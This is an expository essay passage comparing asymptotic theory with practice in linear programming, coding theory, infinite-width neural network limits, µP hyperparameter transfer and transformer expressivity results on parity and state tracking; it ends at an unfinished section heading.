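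Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method of 1984 had a good guarantee and was also useful. It moves through the interior of the polyhedron, rescaling the space at each step so that the current point is far enough from the faces to move a long way. Karmarkar's bound was O(n^3.5 L) operations for n variables and L bits of input, compared with O(n^6 L) for the ellipsoid method. In practice, later interior-point methods usually finish in a few dozen steps, far fewer than the bounds allow, and commercial solvers now offer them alongside simplex.

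Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng gave an explanation of simplex's good behaviour in 2001. Worst-case analysis takes the maximum running time over all inputs, while average-case analysis takes the mean over random inputs, which may look nothing like real ones. Their smoothed analysis combines the two. An adversary picks any input x, normalised to a standard size, and then small random noise alters each number. The smoothed running time is

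max over x of E[T(x + σg)],

where T is the running time, g is Gaussian noise, σ is the amount of noise and E is the average over the noise. For one version of simplex, they proved that this is polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and 1/σ.

The shadow-vertex version of the simplex method projects the polyhedron onto a plane and follows the outline of its shadow, so it can be slow only if the outline has a vast number of corners. That many corners require a very precise arrangement of tiny edges and slight bends, which noise tends to destroy. The method is therefore fast on nearly all inputs close to a bad one.

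Smoothed analysis explains why the simplex method's exponential worst case is little cause for concern, but it gives only a possible explanation of why commercial solvers are fast. Those solvers generally use different rules for choosing edges from the one analyzed. Real problems also contain many exact zeros, because most constraints involve only a few variables, and the Gaussian noise assumed in the analysis would replace every zero.

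Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI added two more theoretical results in November 2026. One refutes the conjecture that a polynomial number of edges is always enough to get from any corner of a polyhedron to any other. A simplex method that only walks along edges between exact corners therefore can't always finish in polynomial time, whichever rule it uses. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, considers the practical relevance limited. An AI gave Huiberts a figure of 10^(10^19) for the dimension of the smallest counterexample in the proof. More importantly, real solvers deliberately shift the constraints a little, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method that does this runs in polynomial time. Together, the refutation and this earlier theorem show that shifting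 the constraints, which programmers were already doing, provably helps.

The other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm, which means that the number of arithmetic steps depends on the numbers of variables and constraints but not on how many digits the data have. This answers a famous question, but experience with the ellipsoid method suggests that the guarantee alone is not a good reason to expect faster solvers.

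### Shannon's missing codes

Shannon's 1948 theorem concerns messages sent through noise. Suppose a channel flips each bit with probability p. A code adds extra bits so that the receiver can correct the mistakes, and its rate R is the fraction of the transmitted bits that carry the message. One might expect that making errors rarer and rarer would force the rate towards zero. Shannon proved that any rate below the channel's capacity is enough, where

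C = 1 − H(p) and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If the channel flips 11% of the bits, C is almost exactly one half. Above capacity, no code can make errors arbitrarily rare.

The proof that good codes exist does not construct one. It assigns each of the 2^(nR) possible messages a codeword of n random bits. The channel flips about pn bits, so the receiver looks for a codeword that differs from the received word in about pn places. Roughly 2^(nH(p)) of the 2^n possible words do, so a given wrong codeword is among them with probability of about 2^(−nC). The probability that at least one wrong codeword is among them is therefore at most about 2^(−n(C − R)), which shrinks towards zero as n grows if R is below C. Since this is an average over random codes, at least one code does at least as well.

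A random code is nearly useless in practice because it has no structure to help with decoding. With 1,000 transmitted bits and a rate of 0.4, the receiver would have to search through 2^400 codewords, or about 10^120. Coding theorists used to joke that they couldn't think of a good code even though almost all codes are good.

Much of the work over the next few decades was on algebraic codes guaranteed to correct every pattern of up to a certain number of errors. These codes were very useful, but the guarantee is stricter than a channel with random noise requires. Long binary codes of rate one half are known to exist that correct any errors in up to about 5.5% of the bits. Shannon's theorem allows nearly the same rate with 11% random errors, because a code can fail on a few unlucky patterns and still almost always work.

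In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which needed only about 17% (0.7 decibels) more signal power than the minimum set by Shannon's limit. The sender encodes the message twice, the second time with the bits in a scrambled order. Two fairly simple decoders then take turns improving each other's estimate of every bit.

Robert Gallager had described codes with a similar decoding method, called low-density parity-check codes, in his 1960 thesis. Each check involves only a few bits, so a decoder can pass probabilities back and forth between bits and checks without searching through all the codewords. Computers at the time were too slow to make this method attractive, and most researchers forgot about the codes until David MacKay, Radford Neal and others rediscovered them in the mid-1990s. They are now part of the Wi-Fi and 5G standards. Gallager's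 codes illustrate Lipton's point about changing computers. Both inventions kept some of the randomness of Shannon's proof while adding enough structure to make decoding feasible.

### Constants, worst cases and targets

The definition of ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, ignores constant factors, which is the main reason it was a poor guide for programmers. Had programmers used it to predict which software would be useful, they would have picked the wrong methods for matrices of every size they could store. The bound on computing pairwise ANDs with shared neurons has the same weakness, as do limits in which a network's width goes to infinity. Testing networks of several finite sizes is a more direct check than refining the exponent.

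In linear programming, the important question was whether the worst case resembled the problems people needed to solve, rather than how large the constant factors were. A similar question applies to Adler and Shavit's lower bound on network width, because a trained network needs only one of the output orderings that the bound covers.

Shannon's theorem guided engineers well, even though it had neither practical constants nor a practical decoder, because capacity is a number in the same units as their measurements. Anyone with a new code could work out how much power it wasted, and the proof that nothing works above capacity showed how much improvement was left. The theorem didn't show how to build a code that came close to capacity, and finding one took 45 years. Famous cases like this one are weak evidence of how often existence proofs turn out to be useful. For a proposed network mechanism,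 the closest equivalent to capacity would be a numerical prediction, such as how much error a layer of a given width should make as more features become active at once.

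## Infinite-width theories of neural networks

The best-known asymptotic results about neural networks describe what happens as the number of neurons in each layer grows without limit. Randomness averages out in a very wide layer, so theorists can calculate things about infinitely wide networks that they can't calculate about real ones. In the first version of this limit, a network fits its training data without changing its internal features, so that version was a poor guide to what trained networks contain. A later version keeps feature learning, and engineers have used it to choose settings for large language models.

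### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out how an infinitely wide network learns. The derivation starts from the fact that a smooth function looks like a straight line close up. Let f(x; w) be the network's output for input x when its weights are w, and let w₀ be its random starting weights. If the weights don't move far,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

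Here ∇f is the gradient, a list of how fast the output changes with each weight.

Gradient descent reduces the squared error on training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) by repeatedly changing the weights by −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Putting this into the approximation shows that the output for any input x changes by

−η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

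K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much correcting the output for one input also changes the output for another.

In an ordinary network, K changes during training because the gradients depend on the weights. To see why it stops changing in a wide one, take a network with one layer of n neurons,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵣ aᵣ φ(uᵣ · x),

where φ is the nonlinear function and the weights aᵣ and uᵣ start as random numbers of about size 1. The factor 1/√n keeps the sum of n random terms at a moderate size.

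That factor also appears in the gradient for every weight, so each weight moves by only about 1/√n. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, that is about 1% of its starting size. The output still changes by a useful amount, because each neuron's contribution changes by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, and n such changes in the same direction add up to about 1. The kernel is an average over the neurons, and each term changes by about 1/√n, so the kernel hardly changes and is constant in the limit.

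With a constant kernel, training becomes kernel regression, a standard statistical method. If the output starts at zero and training runs to the end, the result is

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y,

where X is the list of training inputs and y is the list of correct answers. So the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of the training answers, and the weights in that sum come from K. The architecture and the rule for choosing starting weights determine K before training begins.

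### Convergence without new features

Existence proofs usually leave open whether training finds good weights, but the neural tangent kernel gave theorists a way to prove that it does. Gradient descent might get stuck because the error has many hills and valleys as a function of the weights, but squared error is bowl-shaped as a function of the outputs. When the kernel is fixed, the error on the training data splits into independent components, and component i shrinks as e^(−λᵢt), where t is training time and λᵢ is an eigenvalue of the kernel. If every λᵢ is positive, the training error goes to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues are positive for distinct inputs on a sphere, as long as the activation function φ isn't a polynomial.

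Later proofs covered networks of finite width. According to Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, these proofs often need the weights to stay near their starting values. The paper removes that condition for one kind of training with added noise, but its proof still depends on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue and needs a width that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of training examples. If the hidden constant were 1, a million examples would require layers of 10¹² neurons, which is far too wide to be practical.

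The activations of individual neurons also move by only about 1/√n, which is a problem for interpretability because a researcher who examined such a network after training would find the random features it started with. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) proved that pretraining in this limit is no better than a random start when the network is later trained on a different task. Large language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, so this is a serious defect in a theory of them. Yang and Hu also computed the limit for Word2Vec, an early method of learning word vectors from text. The kernel limit gave US cities and states essentially random vectors, while networks that learned features separated the two groups.

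Jacot and colleagues point out that the tiny changes in the hidden layers matter collectively, so the lower layers contribute to learning. But this contribution is spread over infinitely many neurons, none of which changes noticeably, so there would be no small circuit to find.

### Lazy training

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) coined the term "lazy training" for when a model behaves like its linear approximation throughout training. They showed that it results from a choice of scale and can happen at any width. If a model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same output, so the gradients hardly change as they do. This works for almost any smooth model.

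The factor 1/√n has the same effect in a wide network. If the contributions of all n neurons had the same sign, they could add up to an output of about √n, far more than the task needs, so each neuron only has to change slightly. With a factor of 1/n instead, each neuron has to change by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows, so the features still change in the infinite-width limit.

Chizat and colleagues generated data from a network with three neurons and trained larger networks on it. With small starting weights, the trained neurons lined up with the original three. With large starting weights, training was lazy, and the network fitted the data almost perfectly without its neurons lining up with the original ones. It also did worse on new data. So two networks with nearly the same training error can differ in whether they contain anything meaningful for interpretability researchers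 to find. Standard image-recognition networks also performed worse when Chizat and colleagues made their training lazy, which led them to doubt that lazy training explains the success of deep learning.

### Comparing real networks with their kernels

The kernel might still have been a good enough approximation at practical widths. Earlier studies had compared the accuracy of networks and kernels and reached conflicting conclusions. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) instead compared how quickly their error falls as the training set grows, because the ranking of two methods can reverse with the amount of data.

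They trained a convolutional network, a common design for images, to tell dogs from horses in realistic generated pictures. They scaled the network so that it provably becomes its kernel at infinite width, and trained the kernel versions with the same optimiser and settings. In each case the error fell roughly as a power of the number of images. The last column below follows from the exponents.

| Model | Exponent | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
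|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0.307 | 9.6 times |
| Kernel at infinite width | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Kernel of the real network before training | 0.185 | 42 times |

Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, still well above either kernel. With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, widening the network first lowered its error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. These networks therefore did well partly because they were far from the infinite-width limit. Vyas and colleagues note that the equivalence with the kernel applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is nearly always much smaller.

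The experiments used two image tasks with two classes each, and Vyas and colleagues don't claim the same result for every dataset. The experiments are still enough to show that practical networks can be far from the kernel limit in a way that matters. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a review of the theory, likewise concludes that the neural tangent kernel can't account for the advantages networks gain from learning features.

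### Kernels taken from trained networks

The kernel remains useful for some tasks, such as finding which training examples are responsible for an output. In kernel regression, each prediction is a sum over the training examples, so the formula shows how much each example contributes. For a real network, researchers can compute the gradients at the trained weights instead of the starting ones. The kernel then estimates how much one more small training step on example xᵢ would change the output for x. TRAK, an attribution method from 2023, is based on this idea.

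This use requires the linear approximation to hold only near the trained weights, so the network may have learned many of its features earlier in training. Vyas and colleagues found that kernels taken from fully trained networks kept improving as the training set grew, which suggests that these kernels pick up learned features. This is a good defence of the kernel as a tool, but it doesn't support the idea that features stay fixed during training.

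### A limit that keeps feature learning

A parametrization is a recipe for how the starting weights and learning rates should depend on width. Yang and Hu studied all the recipes that use powers of the width, excluding those that make the activations or outputs blow up and those that leave the network's output unchanged during training. They proved that under each remaining recipe, the infinite-width network either learns features or reduces to kernel regression, but never both. The proof assumes a fixed number of training steps and either tanh or a smoothed ReLU as the nonlinear function. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the result to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight and are common in language-model training.

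With the default recipe in most software, training blows up in wide networks unless the learning rate shrinks as 1/n, where n is the width, and then the network has a kernel limit. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows why with the network f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ)x. By default, each u starts at about size 1 and each v at about 1/√n. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θuᵣ to each vᵣ, where θ is some number of moderate size. This adds the term θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²)x to the output, which is about θnx. At a width of 1,000, the step is about a thousand times too large. Dividing every learning rate by n stops the output from blowing up, but then the u's, which determine the hidden features, hardly change.

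Yang and Hu's alternative is the maximal update parametrization, or µP. It requires that activations start at a moderate size, that nothing grows without bound during training, and that each layer's updates change the activations by an amount that neither vanishes nor grows with width. In the example, µP starts each v at about 1/n and uses a learning rate of 1/n for the v's and n for the u's. The troublesome term becomes (θ/n) × n = θ, and each u changes by about n × θ × 1/n = θ, so neither depends on width. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) states that µP is the only stable recipe of this kind in which every layer learns at the right scale.

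With Adam, the rules for a network of width n are as follows:

| Weights | Variance of starting values | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Independent of n, as usual | Independent of n, as usual |
| Hidden | 1/n, as usual | 1/n instead of constant |
| Output | 1/n² instead of 1/n | 1/n instead of constant |

Adam changes each hidden weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. A neuron adds up n inputs, and if the weight changes line up with those inputs, its total changes by about ηn. Keeping this change constant as n grows requires η to shrink as 1/n. How well the weight changes actually line up with the inputs became important in later tests.

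### From 40 million to 6.7 billion parameters

Training a large model requires choosing hyperparameters such as the learning rate, but trying many values at full size is too expensive. Under the default recipe, settings tuned on a small model transfer poorly to a large one. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V*, the best learning rate changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under µP it stayed nearly the same, so researchers can tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one.

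The largest test tuned settings on a model of about 40 million parameters and used them for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The width went from 256 to 4,096, so the learning rates for hidden and output weights fell by a factor of 16. Tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model had a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter model.

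This comparison was not entirely fair, because the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake and the µP model needed higher numerical precision after its training kept diverging. Smaller tests give cleaner comparisons. On a translation task with equal computing budgets, tuning a quarter-width model under µP gave a median score of 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning the full model directly. Copying settings without µP made training diverge, both on this task and with BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters. For BERT-large, settings copied under µP beat the published ones.

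### How quickly the best settings converge

These successes were partly a puzzle. A small model is useful for tuning a large one only if their best settings are close but the large model performs much better. If the small model performed about as well, nobody would need the large one. *Tensor Programs V* did not explain why both conditions hold.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026; first posted in 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate under μP converges to a positive constant as the width grows. It covers deep linear networks trained by plain gradient descent. After one step, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate η. Under μP, the terms in η² and higher powers vanish as the width grows, so the output becomes linear in η and the squared error becomes a parabola with a fixed minimum. For a single example of standard size and L trained layers,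 the minimum is at η = 1/L, and the best learning rate at width n differs from it by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. Under the default recipe the best learning rate goes to zero, and under the kernel scaling it grows without limit.

Convergence alone doesn't make tuning on small models worthwhile. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) suppose that the loss at width n approaches its limit at a rate of n^(−α), and that the best settings approach theirs at a rate of n^(−β). Because the loss is roughly quadratic near the best settings, an error of n^(−β) in the settings raises the loss by about n^(−2β). Tuning a small model therefore saves computation in the long run only if 2β is greater than α, which infinite-width theory doesn't guarantee. In one artificial task, the best learning rate under µP jumped abruptly at a width of 8,192, so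 tuning on narrower networks would have given a poor learning rate for wider ones.

Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that µP usually works because a few directions in each weight update produce most of the improvement and behave almost identically at every width. These directions would largely determine the best learning rate, while the many remaining directions improve wide models without shifting it much. Their measurements on language models trained with Adam are consistent with this conjecture. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the improvement was spread over more directions. So the reason to trust µP in practice seems to depend on the data and the optimiser as well as on the existence of the limit.

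### Weight decay and tests at pretraining scale

Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The usual version multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. This interferes with µP, which lowers η as the hidden layers get wider. Increasing the width from 256 to 2,048 makes the decay of hidden weights eight times weaker. An "independent" version avoids the problem by multiplying the weights by 1 − λ. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that language models of up to a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens (pieces of text), needed the independent version for the learning rate to transfer well. Training without weight decay gave results between those of the two versions. These experiments suggest that weight decay is one of the main reasons the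 learning rate transfers, although *Tensor Programs V* had listed it among the settings that don't transfer themselves.

Part of the problem is the assumption that weight changes line up with a neuron's inputs. If they didn't line up at all, a neuron's total would change by about η√n instead of ηn. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) measured partial alignment in a kind of language model that doesn't use weight decay, so they scaled the hidden learning rate as n^(−3/4). For a model 16 times wider, this divides the learning rate by 8, while µP divides it by 16. Their rule transferred somewhat better than µP across widths, and with further corrections it also worked across depths and training lengths.

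µP did worse than the alternative in the largest of these tests. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They compared µP with a formula fitted to the best learning rates of smaller models trained with the default recipe and a single rate for all layers. The fitted formula gave clearly better scores on English and Chinese knowledge tests at both sizes, even with weight decay adjusted for µP. Tuning the rate separately for each type of layer brought no noticeable gain, which counts against the idea that some layers learn too slowly under the default recipe.

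It is hard to tell how much of this result is due to width. The models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and both methods had to extrapolate to longer training runs than those used for tuning. The original theory holds the number of training steps fixed as the width grows, so it gives no rule for longer runs, but experiments do. In the formula from Zhou and colleagues, doubling the training data lowers the best learning rate by 22%, and Shigida and colleagues measured a relationship that implies a 21% drop.

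Other researchers are still extending µP. In *σTransfer*, Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026) use a tangent kernel computed at the trained weights to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are. They chose the method's main setting on a one-billion-parameter model and reused it on a seven-billion-parameter model with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Why one limit misled and the other guided

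The theorems about the kernel and feature-learning limits are correct, but real networks differ from both limits. The kernel limit misled people who used it to explain why practical networks succeed, because the scaling that made the mathematics tractable also removed feature learning. Yang and Hu instead started from feature learning, which real networks clearly do, and looked for a limit that preserved it.

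µP also has a less demanding job. Engineers don't need a model with billions of parameters to behave like an infinite one. They need its best learning rate to be close to that of a smaller model, and they can check this cheaply by training at several widths. Such checks exposed the problems with weight decay and alignment, and researchers could correct the rule without giving up the approach.

µP gives interpretability research limited guidance. It shows that very wide networks can learn features, but not which features they learn or how they combine them. An asymptotic proof about a particular mechanism would be more useful if its limit preserved the conditions of a real layer, including how many features are active at once and how precise the weights are.

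## What transformers can express and what training finds

Theorists have proved a lot about which tasks a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, could perform with suitable weights. Other researchers have trained transformers on many of the same tasks and, in a few cases, studied how the trained models work internally. We can therefore compare what the proofs show is possible with what training produces.

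### Universal approximation

The most general result of this kind is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in several versions from 1989 onwards. Let f be a continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, and let φ be any continuous function that isn't a polynomial. For every error ε > 0, there are a number of neurons N and weights aᵣ, uᵣ and bᵣ such that

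|f(x) − Σᵣ aᵣ φ(uᵣ · x + bᵣ)| < ε

for every x in the set, where r runs from 1 to N. In other words, one layer of neurons can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough.

The theorem doesn't limit N or describe what the neurons do. Parity, for example, is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. For strings of 20 bits, a network could compute it with one neuron for each of the 524,288 odd strings. Each neuron computes ReLU(m − 19), where m is the number of input bits that match the neuron's string, so it fires only when all 20 match. The same kind of lookup table can compute any other yes-or-no function of 20 bits.

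In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues described a network that needs only 20 neurons. Neuron j fires if at least j of the bits are 1, and the output adds the odd-numbered neurons and subtracts the even-numbered ones. Three 1s in the input give an output of 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 0. Both networks compute parity exactly with one hidden layer, so the theorem is no reason to expect one mechanism over the other.

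There is also a version for transformers, but according to Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, it fixes the input length and uses a number of layers that grows exponentially with that length. No real model has nearly that many layers.

### How attention works

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information between positions, and ordinary neurons, which process each position separately. In attention, each position j produces a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, and position i produces a query qᵢ. The score sᵢⱼ is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

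αᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ e^(sᵢₘ),

and position i receives the weighted average Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. Equal scores give a plain average, while one score far above the others copies a single value. Many proofs use a simplified version called hard attention, which takes the value only from the position with the highest score.

### Parity

In 2019, transformers seemed unable to compute parity. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no hard-attention transformer computes it at every input length. Fixing a small share of the bits in the right way directs attention to them, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits, however long the input is. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes the parity but not the output.

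For ordinary soft attention, Hahn proved the weaker result that changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the final activation by only O(1/n), so the predicted probabilities approach 50% as strings get longer. This limits the transformer's confidence but not its accuracy, since giving the right answer a probability of 50.1% still counts as correct.

Chiang and Cholak used this gap to build a two-layer transformer that computes parity at any length:

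1. The first attention layer gives every position equal weight, which yields k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the number of positions.
2. At position i, three neurons compute ReLU(k − i − 1), ReLU(k − i) and ReLU(k − i + 1), all divided by n. The first minus twice the second plus the third is 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise, so this step marks position k.
3. In the second attention layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. Their difference is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

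For even n the final difference is ±2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the heads concentrate attention on their positions. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.0000015, and the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.5000004. The implemented version was still right every time on strings of up to 1,000 bits.

Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. Exact rescaling can turn the tiny difference into a confident answer. Real implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which restores the limit on confidence.

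Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on parity under many settings, and none learned it. Changing one weight in their own solution shows why it is hard for training to reach. This weight computes k/n, and its correct value is 1. For a string with 500 ones, a weight of 1.002 makes the network mark position 501 and give the wrong answer. A weight of 1.004 makes it mark position 502, and the answer is right again. The error rises and falls so quickly as the weight changes that its slope gives training no useful direction.

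Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that every transformer that computes parity on long strings has a similar problem. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the average number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. For strings of n bits, it is n for parity, about √n for majority (whether most bits are 1) and 1 for reporting the first bit. The result applies to transformers whose outputs are ±1 and whose width is more than 12 times their number of layers. On long enough strings, even a tiny random change to the weights of such a transformer produces a mean squared change in output of at least about the average sensitivity divided by n. This lower bound is close to 1 for parity and goes to zero for majority as n grows.

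Transformer weights that compute parity sit in a very narrow dip in the error, so small changes to them raise the error sharply. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the dip for parity narrowed steadily as the strings got longer. The dips for the other tasks were far wider and hardly changed with length. During training on 25-bit strings, the error fell at the same moment that the weights became fragile.

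Like a lower bound, this result covers every setting of the weights, but it is a theorem about very long strings and can't explain low accuracy on short ones. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on eight-bit strings, of which there are only 256, and accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1% even on the training examples. The training recipe probably matters too, because Hahn and Rofin got some transformers to learn 25 bits.

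*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers can't learn parity once the strings are long enough. At those lengths, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many strings on which no single flip changes the output, and parity has none. The first-bit task has none either, so the theorem also covers it, but transformers learn that task fairly easily at moderate lengths. As with matrix multiplication, the length at which the result takes effect matters a lot. Other bounds depend on the surrounding architecture. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, notes that one attention layer can compute parity if the neural network after it can grow with the input.

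The first-bit task also shows how a negative result can be useful. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on 10-bit strings and found that they did hardly better than guessing on 1,000-bit strings. Hahn's O(1/n) limit suggested that they failed because the first position's share of the attention shrinks as more positions compete for it. Multiplying the attention scores by log n fixed the problem. The same change helped a translation system trained on short sentences and tested on long ones, raising its BLEU score from 11.4 to 12.4.

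### State tracking and the class TC0

Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times, and we have to work out their final order. Mathematically, this means composing a sequence of permutations. Many other tasks, such as tracking the variables in a program, reduce to this one.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on such tasks by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input's length. A transformer layer averages over positions and then does the same small calculation at each one. If the transformer's numbers have O(log n) bits, where n is the input's length, a fixed number of layers of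 gates can do both. A transformer with this precision and a fixed number of layers can therefore solve only problems in TC0.

David Barrington showed in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class of circuits whose depth grows with log n. Complexity theorists widely believe that NC1 is larger than TC0. If so, no fixed set of weights can track five shuffled cups over sequences of every length. (For three cups, a fixed depth is enough.)

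The bound rules out much less for sequences of ordinary length, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out. A transformer can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, doubling the length it covers with each layer. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles and 12 layers for 4,096. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a language model can't track state in a paragraph of text, or that there is no such mechanism to look for. The comparison with shallow circuits does suggest looking for parallel mechanisms instead of step-by-step simulation.

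A model can also get more depth by writing intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The amount of extra power depends on the number of steps:

- With O(log n) steps and O(log n) bits of precision, transformers stay in TC0, according to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.
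- With a number of steps proportional to n, they can solve every task that needs only a fixed number of states, including the five cups, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows. The model can simply write down the order after each shuffle.
- With polynomially many steps, they solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a result from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

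Chain of thought also makes parity easy to learn. If the model writes the running parity after each bit, every step depends on only two bits. Hahn and Rofin found that with these intermediate steps, the weights were robust even at lengths around 300. For tasks like these, researchers should expect part of the mechanism to be in the written text, although the proofs don't guarantee that a trained model relies on what it writes.

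### Candidate algorithms inside trained models

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, turned constructions like these into hypotheses about trained models. They trained transformers on a million sequences of 100 permutations, of either three or five objects, to give the objects' order after each permutation. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. Before examining the models' internals, they listed the algorithms a transformer might use and worked out the observable signs of each.

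| Algorithm | Layers needed for 100 permutations | Sequence length for which layer l holds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential: apply one permutation per layer | About 100 | Up to l |
| Parallel: do everything at once (known only for three objects) | A fixed number | All lengths, after a fixed layer |
| Associative: combine pairs, then pairs of pairs | 7 | Up to about 2^l |
| Parity-associative: find the parity first, then the rest as above | About 7 | Parity at all lengths after a fixed layer, full order up to about 2^l |

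Parity here means whether an odd or even number of two-object swaps would produce the final order. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders.

To test these predictions, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the order or its parity from each layer. They also changed the first permutation in a sequence, then copied activations from the original run into the altered one to see which restored the original answer.

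Some models matched the associative algorithm and others matched the parity-associative one, and the two kinds of test always gave the same result. No model matched the sequential or parallel algorithm. A 12-layer model has room for only about 12 sequential steps, so it isn't surprising that none matched the sequential one. The lack of a match for the parallel algorithm is more informative, because a proof shows that this algorithm exists for three objects.

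The parity-associative algorithm was a surprise because no theorist seems to have proposed it before. Models that used it had attention heads that picked out the odd permutations, so training found a way to compute parity over sequences of up to 100 steps. The task supplied the right answer after every step, which let a model start with short sequences and may have helped.

The same architecture could learn either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if not. In some cases, changing the order of the training data changed which algorithm a model learned. Training a model to predict parity beforehand pushed it towards the parity-associative algorithm. The difference matters in practice because models that learned the associative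 algorithm generally did better on longer sequences.

Li and colleagues caution that the test results are necessary but not sufficient evidence for each algorithm, and that language models might track situations in ordinary text in another way. Even so, their work is probably the best example of constructions helping interpretability research. The associative algorithm came from expressivity proofs, which were detailed enough to yield predictions that measurements could have contradicted. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such constructions, recommends them as starting points for designing interpretability experiments.

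Later results are more mixed. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four levels: setting a variable once, reassigning it, updating it from its own value and swapping variables. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels but got worse on the other two as the problems grew longer, with scores falling to nearly zero on the hardest ones. This roughly fits the theory, but transformers trained directly on the benchmark failed to generalise to longer sequences even on the first level, which they can express in theory. They also failed to learn the hardest level at the training length, although Li and colleagues' models had learned a similar task.

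The same paper also describes a misleading impossibility proof. The Gated DeltaNet architecture updates a stored matrix as it reads each token. An earlier theorem showed that a version without negative eigenvalues can't compute parity, but trained networks of this kind succeeded on the benchmark's third level, which includes counting tasks of the same type. The theorem assumed exact arithmetic. Real computers round numbers, which makes parity possible, and the paper gives a construction that computes it using the rounding errors. The construction doesn't show whether the trained networks also use them.

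### In-context learning as gradient descent

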